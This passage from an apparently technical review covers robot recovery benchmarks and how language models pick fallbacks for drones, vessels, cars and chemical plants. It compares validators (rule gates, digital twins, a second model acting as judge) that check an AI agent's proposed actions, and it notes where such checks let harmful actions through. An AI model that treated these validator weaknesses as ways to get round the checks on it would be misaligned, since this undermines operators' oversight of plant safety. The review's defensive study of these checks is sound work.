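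By 2026, researchers were also training robot-arm policies directly on disturbed states. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a correction policy that takes over from the ordinary policy for 30 steps and then returns control. They trained it on another policy's successful recoveries from disturbed states where that policy recovered more than 60% of the time and the ordinary policy less than 40%. In simulation, the correction policy raised the ordinary policy's recovery rate from 64.4% to 71.2%, and adding a monitor that determines when it takes over raised the rate to 75.5%.

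Going back 30 steps and rerunning the ordinary policy worked slightly better, at 74.0% without the monitor and 77.0% with it. A simulator can restore an earlier state exactly, but a real robot would have to undo its actions, and it may not be able to put a fallen object back.

### Returning to safety or returning to the task

A safety filter succeeds if it prevents harm, for example by stopping a robot arm before it hits a vase. Benchmarks for robot recovery, however, mostly measure whether the robot goes on to finish its task. An arm that withdraws and waits for help scores zero, while one that knocks something over while completing the task can get full marks if the task's definition of success does not mention that object. Cao and Bansal count completed, failed and unfinished runs separately, which distinguishes stopping safely from finishing the task.

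RoboRecover tests whether a policy can return to the original task and finish it after something goes wrong. It uses two collections of simulated tasks for robot arms, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and recreates a disturbed state by replaying recorded actions up to the point of the error. The robot might have lost its grip, approached the wrong object or pushed something out of place. The policy then takes over from that state.

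On the LIBERO benchmark, all six policies succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from normal starts, but the best from disturbed starts, π0.5, succeeded only 64.40% of the time. UnifoLM did better than π0.5 from normal starts (98.83% against 94.17%) but fell to 48.00% from disturbed ones. An engineer who chose between them by ordinary success rate would have picked the one that was worse at recovering from mistakes.

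The 64.40% recovery rate applies only to a selected set of failures. Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage and kept only states from which four screening policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. Of the 200 LIBERO test states, 127 came from random errors added to the robot's movements, 31 from people steering the robot into trouble, and only 42 from the policies' own mistakes.

The RoboTwin states all came from runs that a policy had failed. That policy recovered in 15% to 20% of trials, while the best alternative recovered in 58% to 70%. Choosing states this way puts the original policy at a disadvantage, which explains part of the gap. Even so, handing control to a different policy looks more promising than letting the same one retry.

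In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failures that six policies produced on their own and sorted them by what recovery requires. At level 1, the robot only has to repeat a failed action, and at level 2, it has to adapt the action to an object that has moved slightly. At level 3, it must first restore the object, for example by setting a displaced bowl upright, and at level 4, it must clear away something else that now blocks the task. The table gives the best score any of the six policies achieved in each group of tasks.

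| Task group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| Goal | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

These scores are far below those in RoboRecover, but the two benchmarks use different policies and choose their states differently. The decline from level 1 to level 4 is more informative because it shows that the policies can often repeat a movement but seldom carry out a repair that was not part of the original task.

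Liu and colleagues then added 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data of two policies. GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT also recovered slightly more often, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. Policies also fail during ordinary tasks, so better recovery should have raised these success rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy also has to recognise its own mistake as it happens, which it doesn't learn by practising from ready-made failures.

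Demonstrations of recovery are slow to collect on a robot because someone has to set up each failure, steer the arm through the correction and reset the scene. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings of people demonstrating corrections with their hands, which yielded about 517 examples an hour compared with 49 on the robot. A gripper cannot copy a hand's movements, so the method takes only four numbers from each moment of a human correction, describing how large the remaining correction is and how it is spread over the next short period. The robot learns the direction of the correction and how to grip from a much smaller set of demonstrations collected on the robot itself. A separate output, the recovery gate, estimates whether the robot needs to correct anything.

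They tested this on real robots with four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup, and made 20 attempts per task from failed starting positions.

| Training data and method | Success from failed starts | Success from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successful robot runs | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human corrections | 8.8% | 42.5% |
| 50 successful robot runs and 50 robot corrections | 52.5% | 56.3% |
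| The same, plus 300 human corrections mixed in directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, using EgoRecovery | 85.0% | 80.0% |

Human corrections helped little without robot corrections, but combining the two was a good use of an operator's time. Collecting 50 robot and 300 human corrections takes about as long as collecting 80 robot corrections, which gave only 60.0% success on their own. The failed starts were variations on those in the training data, so the results do not extend to kinds of failure that nobody had demonstrated. The gate mattered mainly when nothing was wrong. Success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70% when Ge and colleagues left the correction signal on all the time.

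## Using language models to choose a fallback

A robot can learn to recover from failures that someone has demonstrated or simulated, but some hazards are so unusual that nobody has prepared for them. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft about to land on a burning building. Its position estimate is accurate, its motors work and nothing blocks its path, so a controller that checks only these things would land anyway. Engineers could add a fire detector, but it would miss other hazards, such as a flock of birds or a crowd on the roof.

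Large language models and vision-language models (which also take images) can often recognise such a hazard without having seen an example of it, because of their general training. They can also pick a suitable response from a list, such as landing in a field instead.

However, these models are slow. When Sinha and colleagues had a drone query GPT-4 over a network and asked for written-out reasoning, an answer took 18.9 seconds on average. If a car holds its speed during a wait that long and must still stop within 60 m, the braking formula from the first section limits it to 3.1 m/s, or 11 km/h. With no delay, the limit would be 24.5 m/s.

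Language models also lack information about how a particular machine moves. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may tell a drone to land in a car park without accounting for whether the route there passes over people. The drone may also be unable to reach the car park by the time the advice arrives.

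### How AESOP keeps its options open

AESOP, the method of Sinha and colleagues, combines a fast anomaly detector, a slower language model and a planner that accounts for the language model's delay.

Before the flight, an object detector turns images from normal operation into short descriptions of what is where. A small language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. In flight, the software embeds each new description and looks for the closest match among the stored ones. If e is the new embedding and eᵢ a stored one, the simplest anomaly score is

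s = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a score near −1 means that the drone's current observation is almost identical to an earlier one. In most of the tests, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of normal observations, each compared with all the others. About 5% of normal observations therefore set off an alarm. This rate is acceptable because an alarm only sends a question to the slower model, but it would be far too high if every alarm made the drone land.

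The slower model receives a description of the scene and a list of recovery regions the drone can reach. It outputs the number of a region, or 0 if the drone should carry on.

The planner has to keep all these options available until the answer arrives. Let K be the longest time, in steps, that the answer may take. At every step of normal flight, the planner computes a nominal plan and a recovery plan for each of several regions, under these conditions:

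- every plan follows the drone's dynamics and stays within its limits;
- each recovery plan reaches its region within a horizon T, which is longer than K;
- all the plans begin with the same command;
- the recovery plans share all their commands for the first K steps.

The shared first command comes from Fallback-Safe MPC, and AESOP adds the last condition. When the alarm goes off, the planner fixes the list of regions and starts counting K down. The drone can continue towards its goal only while every region on the list stays within reach. It usually slows down and descends while it waits.

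In one simulated flight, the alarm went off while the drone could still reach two grassy fields, and the language model took 1.5 seconds to choose one to land in. Fallback-Safe MPC does not allow for this delay, so the drone flew on until it could no longer reach the field, and it came down on unsafe ground. Under AESOP, the drone stayed within reach of the field while it waited, then landed there.

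Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner has a valid set of plans at the start, the drone will never break its limits and will always have at least one recovery region within reach. If the model picks a region, the drone will be in it by T + 1 steps after the alarm. The proof assumes that

- the drone can stay in each recovery region indefinitely;
- the planner's dynamics model is exact;
- the answer arrives within K steps.

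The proof does not cover whether the detector notices the hazard or whether the model picks a sensible region. It also guarantees only one region, and if no others are available, the model can choose only between going there and carrying on. The proof assumes exact dynamics, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC allows for disturbances up to a known size. In one test on a real drone, air pushed back from the landing surface made the drone jump upwards before it landed, an effect that the planner's model did not include.

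### Drone and driving tests

In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment, the drone under AESOP always reached the region that the language model had chosen. Fallback-Safe MPC did so in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for a route only after the model's answer arrived did so in 15%. AESOP's perfect score is expected from the proof, because the simulation assumed that every answer arrived within 1.5 seconds. The score also counts reaching the chosen region as a success even if the region was a poor choice.

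Answers took longer in the hardware tests. Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average, and set K to 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of the answers. About one answer in twenty would arrive too late for the guarantee to hold, although none did during the flights. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do when an answer is late. The fast detector took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer, about 357 times faster than GPT-4, and the whole control loop could run ten times a second.

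The real drone had to land on a red box in a cluttered room. When another drone was already on the box, it landed on a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor triggered the alarm, but the language model's output allowed the drone to continue, and it landed as planned. These flights show that the parts work together on hardware, but there were too few to estimate a success rate, and the drone's position came from a motion-capture system.

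Sinha and colleagues also tested the language models' judgement on written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might encounter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used on the real drone, recognised 82% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 recognised 89% and wrongly called for a fallback in 10%, but took six times as long to answer in the hardware timings. To use GPT-4, a designer would have had to keep every recovery region within reach for about 19 seconds and plan further ahead than that.

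The driving test covered only detection. It used scenes from the CARLA driving simulator based on real failures of self-driving software, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes passed. The detector reached 0.95 with Mistral, a fairly large embedding model, while GPT-4V reached 0.90 when given the images and asked directly.

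The 0.95 accuracy depended on giving the anomaly detector a correct list of the objects in each scene. With lists from a real object detector, Mistral's accuracy fell to about 0.70, partly because the object detector tended to describe ordinary simulated stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The object detector had learned from real photographs, so it might do better on a real road. Sinha and colleagues also tried embedding the camera images without listing objects. On routes missing from the stored data, that version flagged 57% of normal scenes because it treated anything that looked new as an anomaly.

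### How FORTRESS prepares in advance

AESOP's recovery regions have to exist before the alarm, and in the tests engineers defined them by hand. During normal operation, FORTRESS, the method of Ganai and colleagues, uses language models to find landing places and anticipate dangers, so that it needs only quick calculations in an emergency.

Engineers first write general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. Periodically, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a strategy, and the software uses depth readings to convert these places into 3D positions. Another model lists about ten types of failure that could occur in these surroundings, such as "High Temperature" or "Worker Injury".

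To identify dangerous places, the software then embeds each failure type and measures its distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from descriptions of scenes known to be safe. It sets a threshold for each failure type so that nearly all the safe descriptions lie beyond it. If 95% of them are at least 0.30 from "Worker Injury", a new description at a distance of 0.24 counts as dangerous and one at 0.35 does not. In tests with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the method accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder, whom the robot might knock over, even though it had no examples of such accidents.

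Each failure type has its own threshold, so false alarms can add up. If there are ten types and 5% of safe descriptions fall inside each threshold, between 5% and 50% of safe descriptions could fall inside at least one. In the main tests, 2% to 34% of safe descriptions were wrongly flagged, depending on the embedding model and the surroundings.

When an alarm goes off, a planner searches for a path to one of the stored places. The path must stay at least a set distance from every obstacle and identified danger. If the planner finds no such path, it tries another place or strategy. Once it finds one, a conventional controller steers the robot along it.

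Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot will keep the required distance from hazards if the planner allows for steering errors. Suppose a drone must stay 1.5 m from a hazard and can stray 0.1 m from its path. The straight line between two points on the path must then stay at least 1.6 m from the hazard. If the planner keeps the points 1.7 m away, they can be up to 2√(1.7² − 1.6²) ≈ 1.15 m apart. But to be sure of ending within 0.5 m of its goal, the drone needs the stricter limit of less than 0.4 m between points. Like AESOP's proof, this one covers only the robot's movement, so the planner won't keep a safe distance from a fire that the software fails to recognise.

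Ganai and colleagues compared the thresholds with the simpler method of asking a language model whether each described scene was safe. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Test data | FORTRESS, best embedding model | FORTRESS, two other embedding models | Best model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat (written scenes) | 0.97 | 0.81, 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Car (written scenes) | 0.90 | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.86 |
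| Four-legged robot (real data) | 0.90 | 0.73, 0.66 | 0.87 |

FORTRESS scores highest on every dataset only if the engineer picks the right embedding model, and the best one was different for each dataset. The embedding model that did best on the boat data scored 0.73 on the robot data, well below the 0.87 that OpenAI's o3-mini reached when prompted directly.

FORTRESS scored slightly higher than o3-mini on the robot data, 0.90 against 0.87, but the two made different kinds of errors. FORTRESS wrongly flagged 2% of safe descriptions, compared with 20% for o3-mini, but missed 18% of the dangerous ones, compared with 5%. If hitting a hazard is much worse than taking a detour, o3-mini was the better choice on this data.

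FORTRESS has a much clearer advantage in speed. It checked one description in 0.011 seconds, while o3-mini took 3.2 seconds. A planner that checked 100 positions in turn would need about a second with FORTRESS and more than five minutes with o3-mini. Finding the path took another 1.3 seconds on the drone's computer. The slow steps, which took 4 to 16 seconds each, had already run during normal flight.

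In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of trials. Ganai and colleagues compared it with a planner based on AESOP, to which they added FORTRESS's method of finding roofs. That planner avoided physical obstacles but not dangers that depend on meaning, and it sometimes chose a roof where people were having a party. Another planner kept away from every object it detected and often found nowhere to land. On a real drone in a room with model buildings, FORTRESS chose a roof garden over a burning building, a construction site and a rooftop car park.

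A landing site stored several seconds ago may no longer be safe, so the software has to check it again before landing. FORTRESS also doesn't reserve time for planning, whereas AESOP reserves time for its language model. A drone that can hover may not need the reserved time, but a fixed-wing aircraft could fly past its landing site while the planner is still searching.

### Later systems on water and roads

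The models in both studies are out of date, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer systems still divide the work in the same way, however. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that use such models, concludes that any check running at the speed of the controller must require little computation and be fixed in advance. A slow model's judgement can come later if a faster part of the system keeps the robot safe in the meantime.

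*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's detector for an unmanned vessel. After an alarm, a remote operator may need more than 20 seconds to take control, and the vessel has to do something sensible until then. The software draws up to 15 short, numbered routes over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or has the vessel hold its position. The software fixes the routes to points on the map when the alarm goes off, so they don't shift while the model is working.

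If the answer is late or garbled, or if no route is clear, the vessel holds its position. This is the default that AESOP lacked, although Christensen and colleagues note that stopping can itself be dangerous at sea. The vessel starts from rest and moves at one knot, about half a metre per second, so a ten-second wait makes very little difference.

Researchers tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on 40 harbour scenes that showed diving flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. An image generator had added the fires and signs to real photographs. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The models' choices also matched people's judgements more often than choices made by simple rules based only on the shape of the open water. In a trial on a real vessel, the alarm, the manoeuvre and the operator's takeover worked in sequence.

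*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, in simulated driving. An ordinary driving system proposes paths, and a rule-based check looks for collisions and other problems. If the check rejects all of them, the language model picks a manoeuvre from a library, such as braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle or reversing. The check returns the reasons for any rejection, and the model can then adjust the manoeuvre or try another.

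This improved the success rates of three different driving systems and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Some of the improvement came from extra object detectors, which caught many pedestrians that the driving system had missed. The language model helped more when the car had to get out of a difficult position. Sometimes no manoeuvre in the library passed the check, and the car avoided a collision only by stopping where it was.

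Other recent work applies the same kind of judgement to where a robot may go. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast image model to find possible landing sites for a drone, then a slower model to check them for crowds and temporary structures, which a search for flat ground would miss. In simulation and on hardware, CORE, the method in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), performed almost as well as a version given the correct safety rules for its surroundings.

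Language models still can't be relied on to choose well in every emergency. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) tested them on six robot decision tasks. Models that did well on clearly specified tasks could become unreliable when the situation was ambiguous and they had to put safety ahead of another goal, as is often the case after an anomaly.

### Proposing actions for a process plant

Many faults in chemical plants develop over minutes, which leaves time for a language model to answer several times. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe a design in which the model can propose actions but has no authority to carry them out:

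1. A monitoring system reports the fault and the state of the plant.
2. Software retrieves the relevant facts from a knowledge graph, a database of the equipment, its connections, its operating modes and its limits.
3. The language model uses these facts to propose an action in a fixed format.
4. A validator accepts the proposal or rejects it with a reason, such as which limit it would break and by how much. After a rejection, the model tries again.
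5. If the model uses up its allowed attempts, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

Ordinary controllers keep running the valves and pumps throughout. Vyas and colleagues distinguish three patterns of recovery, which differ in what the model has to propose.

| Pattern | What the model chooses | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A: discrete mode | A route through the plant's operating modes, and the equipment to switch on in each | Wrong route, extra equipment, a component that does not exist |
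| B: setpoints | New targets for the ordinary controllers, such as a lower feed rate | A target the plant cannot reach, or reaches too slowly |
| C: both in stages | An operating mode, then new targets within it | Taking feedback about one stage as a failure of the other |

Simple rules can check most proposals in pattern A against a list of allowed modes and equipment. Checking proposals in pattern B usually requires a simulation, because a target within the permitted range may still be unreachable. For example, the system may be unable to reach a target of 340 K because the cooling valve is already fully open.

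Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested patterns A and B on two simulated plants. One was a mixing module in which three tanks fill in turn and then empty into a fourth through a main or bypass pump. The other was a stirred-tank reactor, where the model could change the targets for temperature, liquid level and feed flow. They used two small, cheap language models and ran each fault ten times.

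| Plant and fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module, pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing module, weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing module, clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing module, faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing module, leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor, fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

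The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing module, but the five faults it lists account for only 50 runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of those 50.

In the mixing module, GPT-4o-mini never left out needed equipment, but it made two kinds of mistakes. When the pump was weakened, it often chose the bypass correctly but also switched on the main pump. When the sensor was faulty, it sometimes switched to the bypass although the main pump was fine. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the model to the chosen route's equipment, which would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

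In the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the engineered fallback had to take over, even when the plant kept operating. GPT-4o-mini's six failures with the stuck valve were therefore failures to find an acceptable proposal within the allowed attempts, not accidents. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run with that fault but always found an acceptable proposal. Corrections never led to a successful run for GPT-4o-mini, which kept misinterpreting the problem.

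### When a table or an ordinary controller is better

The strongest reason to use a language model is that it might handle a fault nobody listed, but these experiments did not test that. The monitoring system identified the fault for the model, and the simulation that checked the model's proposals already included that fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot test a response to a fault no one has modelled.

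For the mixing module, the correct responses fit in a table with five entries. Four of the faults require the bypass pump, and the faulty sensor requires no change. A program using this table would have succeeded in every run, with no delay and no wrong switches. The language model worked out the responses from general facts about the plant, but someone had to enter those facts, and the tutorial describes building the knowledge graph as the largest cost of deployment. When an engineer can list the faults and their remedies, a lookup table is the better choice.

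The reactor's fouling fault also has a conventional solution. As deposits build up, the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The remedy is to reduce the feed so that the reaction produces less heat. An engineer could program the controller to do this whenever the valve has been fully open for a set time. Vyas and colleagues did not compare the language models with such a rule. A model is more useful when several faults interact or when the relevant evidence is in written notes and procedures, provided that the plant can wait for the model's response.

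In these tests, each decision took two to three seconds, and a complete run, including simulations and repeated attempts, took between 31 and 54 seconds on average. That is fast enough for many batch processes but far too slow for choosing a tokamak's ramp-down during a pulse, so a language model could help there only before the pulse begins.

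## Checking a proposed action before it is carried out

In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant, the language model GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios. But in several further trials, it kept proposing to send more liquid out of a drum that was running dry, even though it had the drum's readings. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct diagnosis is a poor guide to whether an action is acceptable, so assessors should judge the action separately. A model that can't identify the fault may still respond well by holding the plant steady and asking someone to verify a sensor.

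A validator can apply fixed rules, simulate the action, or have a second language model review the proposal. Each method can let a harmful action through, for different reasons.

### Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure

At a minimum, the agent must have permission to send the command. In the acetone plant, software rejects any command not on the agents' list and any target outside its permitted range. For the reflux drum, which collects condensed vapour from the top of the distillation column, that range is 16 to 40 kilomoles (kmol) of liquid. A target of 16 kmol passes this check even when the drum is leaking.

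*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes software that checks proposed actions against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows how its equipment connects. The software confirms that the named equipment exists and that a command can move it, compares the action with the position the equipment takes when it fails, and traces the effects downstream. It covers only structural errors and actions listed as forbidden. In a test with 43 proposals written for the purpose, it caught every bad proposal of these two kinds. Schall also ran language models 50 times on industrial scenarios. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the software again caught every proposal of these kinds. It would still pass a permitted action that is wrong for the situation.

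The ADMIT framework (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) also requires the agent to submit a record with each proposal. The record lists the evidence behind the action, the checks the agent has made and the hazard it is addressing. Software then puts the record through up to five gates:

- T0: the record is complete, and everything it refers to exists.
- T1: the evidence it cites is in a trusted log and is sufficient for this kind of command.
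- T2: it identifies the hazard that the action is meant to address.
- T3: the agent has authority for the command in the plant's current operating mode, has followed the written procedure, and meets the requirements on confidence and on reversing the action.
- T4: a simulation predicts acceptable consequences.

The trusted log holds measurements, alarms and pump states. A language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Riskier commands need more support. To change a target, for example, the agent must show that the controller is in automatic mode and its measurement has been verified. To open the reactor's emergency vent, it needs evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan.

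Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates with an agent that made a prepared inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12 proposals and let eight through. The blocked proposals were four attempts to bypass a protective function, six requests for venting or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two target changes with missing procedural steps.

Gates T0 to T3 do not predict what an action will do, so an agent that lowered the target for a leaking drum could pass them by citing real readings and following the procedure for changing targets. The gates can also block a useful action because its record is faulty. In the main comparison, common reasons for rejection were missing or out-of-order procedural steps and citations of evidence that was not in the log.

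### Simulating the consequences

A digital twin can show that lowering the drum's target would empty it sooner. In the acetone plant, the twin starts from the current state, keeps the present faults active, and simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed action. The validator accepts a proposal outright if the affected readings return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes, with no limit broken and no new high-priority alarm. When GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, its first proposal met these conditions in only 3% of decisions.

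If no proposal meets the standard, the validator ranks the candidates against doing nothing. An action that avoids a trip ranks above one that leads to a trip, and a later trip ranks above an earlier one. The validator carries out the best candidate if it improves on doing nothing, and schedules another decision ten minutes later.

Gate T4 uses the same simulation with a different rule. For a reading s with a normal value s₀ and an upper limit L, the safety margin is

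m = (L − s)/(L − s₀).

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. T4 finds the smallest margin that any monitored reading reaches during the 30 minutes. It rejects an action if a reading crosses its limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. Suppose the reading with the smallest margin is reactor pressure, which is normally 3.0 bar and has a limit of 4.0 bar. With no action, it would peak at 3.5 bar, a margin of 0.5. T4 would accept an action that raised the peak to 3.65 bar, a margin of 0.35, even though this is slightly worse than taking no action. It would reject an action that raised the peak to 3.75 bar, a margin of 0.25.

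The two rules also treat actions that only delay a trip differently. Suppose doing nothing leads to a trip in 10 minutes, and the best available action delays it to 25 minutes. The twin's ranking selects that action, but T4 rejects it because a reading still crosses its limit. The extra 15 minutes could be valuable to a human operator.

Both rules depend on the twin's accuracy. *Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins* (2025) writes the relation between a plant and its twin as

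f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) + Δ(x, u).

Here f gives the plant's next state after command u in state x, f̂ gives the twin's prediction, and Δ is the mismatch between them. The mismatch includes physics missing from the twin, wrong parameters and outside disturbances. After an anomaly it also includes the fault, until someone estimates it and adds it to the twin.

For example, suppose the drum is leaking 100 kmol an hour but the twin simulates a leak of 80. If all the other flows match, the twin will overestimate the drum's contents by 10 kmol after 30 minutes. A plan that appears to leave 18 kmol in the drum will actually leave 8, which is below the 10.59 kmol at which the plant trips.

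*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, recommends comparing the twin's predictions with what happens and using the documented errors to set safety margins. If the twin can be wrong by 10 kmol, the validator should accept only plans that the twin predicts will leave more than 20.59 kmol. That would prevent the trip in the example but also rule out some plans that would have worked. The documented errors will mostly come from normal operation, and the twin is likely to be less accurate when the plant is faulty.

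### A second language model as judge

A language model can review a proposed action without a plant simulator or a written set of rules for every command. In the acetone plant, the language model acting as judge receives the proposed commands, the plant's readings, the diagnosis and the relevant facts about the equipment. It is instructed to decide whether the action addresses the fault, moves the controls in the right direction, keeps away from protective limits and is proportionate to the problem. If the judge rejects every proposal, the agent sends no new command.

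The judge is a second call to the model that proposed the action, so if the model is wrong about how the drum works, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Older forms of redundancy have the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running copies of a component gives little protection against a design fault that all the copies share, which is why designers use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A judge built on a different model might share fewer errors with the proposer, but Vyas and Mercangöz did not test one.

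### Five arrangements compared on one plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements: no check beyond the basic one on permitted commands, a language-model judge, the digital twin, gates T0 to T3, and gates T0 to T4. The plant model has 113 variables and simulates the production of about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater or a leak, and the other ten combine two or three.

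When faults would stop the plant if nobody acted, they last for at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed just by waiting. At each decision, the agent can make up to four proposals, each with at most three commands.

The researchers ran the comparison with four language models. Each model made a decision when an alarm or a lasting abnormal reading signalled a fault, and decided again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The researchers also ran GPT-5 nano under an earlier protocol that allowed a new decision every five minutes. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. When no agent acted, 18 did.

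| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gates T0–T3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Gates T0–T4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every arrangement did better than having no agent, and most of the improvement came without any validator. With event-driven decisions, no check was clearly best for the three stronger models. With gates T0 to T3, GPT-5 nano had its fewest stops and Qwen3 had its most, while Mistral had seven stops with every check. Seven scenarios were hard for nearly every arrangement, which probably explains why the count was so often seven. There were few other cases in which the validators could make a difference.

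Checks mattered more when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. In one scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, which would have stopped the plant at about 178 minutes. The unchecked agent and the one with a judge repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. This avoided the original shutdown but upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum ran low, and the plant tripped at about 237 and 246 minutes respectively, after the vent had recovered. An action chosen with the digital twin kept the plant running.

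The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. It had 13 stops unchecked, 15 with a judge and 7 with gates T0 to T3. In four of the scenarios, a single pump fails and the remedy is to start the standby. Llama did nothing in these scenarios when unchecked, but with the gates it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. These cases probably account for four of the six stops avoided.

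A check that only blocked bad actions could not have produced this result, because Llama had not proposed any action to block. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required record and the reasons given for rejections guided the model to a usable command. The arrangements with gates also used a language model to plan the response, which may have helped, so the result supports the whole arrangement but does not show how much the gates contributed by themselves.

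In repeated trials on six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, more information alone, whether an operating manual or further explanation of the plant's behaviour, did not consistently improve results.

The study also estimates that the faults cost $399,000 across the 20 scenarios when no agent acted, and that the best arrangement, GPT-5 nano with gates T0 to T3, recovered $265,000. But $360,000 of the loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 for each of the 18 stops, so the savings largely reflect the same counts shown in the table.

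### The leaking drum

In one fault, the reflux drum leaked 100 kmol an hour, starting at minute 10. Without an agent, the drum reached its low-level trip at about minute 46. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions with no check on its actions, the trip came at about minute 23, after the agent had lowered the target for the drum's level.

The flows show why this was the wrong move. In normal operation, about 153 kmol of condensed liquid enters the drum each hour. Of this, 80 returns to the column as reflux and 73 leaves as product. The level controller can change only the product flow. When the leak starts, the level falls below its target and the controller cuts the product flow. If it shuts that flow off completely and the others stay the same, the drum loses about 27 kmol an hour instead of 100.

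Lowering the target removes this protection. The level is now above its target, so the controller draws off more product while the leak continues. The agent may have been trying to match the target to the falling level, which would eliminate the controller's error but empty the drum faster.

The digital twin's simulation led to a different action, which reduced the feed to the plant and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column controller cools the top by sending reflux back from the drum, so a higher temperature target requires less reflux and leaves more liquid in the drum. The level stayed above the trip point until the leak ended, ten minutes after the plant would otherwise have stopped.

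The product valve, the reflux pump and the feed all affect the drum, so a validator has to consider more than the reading that raised the alarm. The twin could do this reliably because it had the exact size of the leak. In a real plant, the twin would have to estimate the leak from the falling level and the measured flows.

### When no permitted action works

In four scenarios, the condenser at the top of the column loses 80% of its cooling effectiveness, alone or with other faults. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open. Opening it fully would bring cooling to only about a third of normal (0.2 × 100/60) if the temperatures stayed the same. The drum would then receive about 50 kmol of liquid per hour, while normal reflux alone removes 80 kmol per hour. The plant stops 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault.

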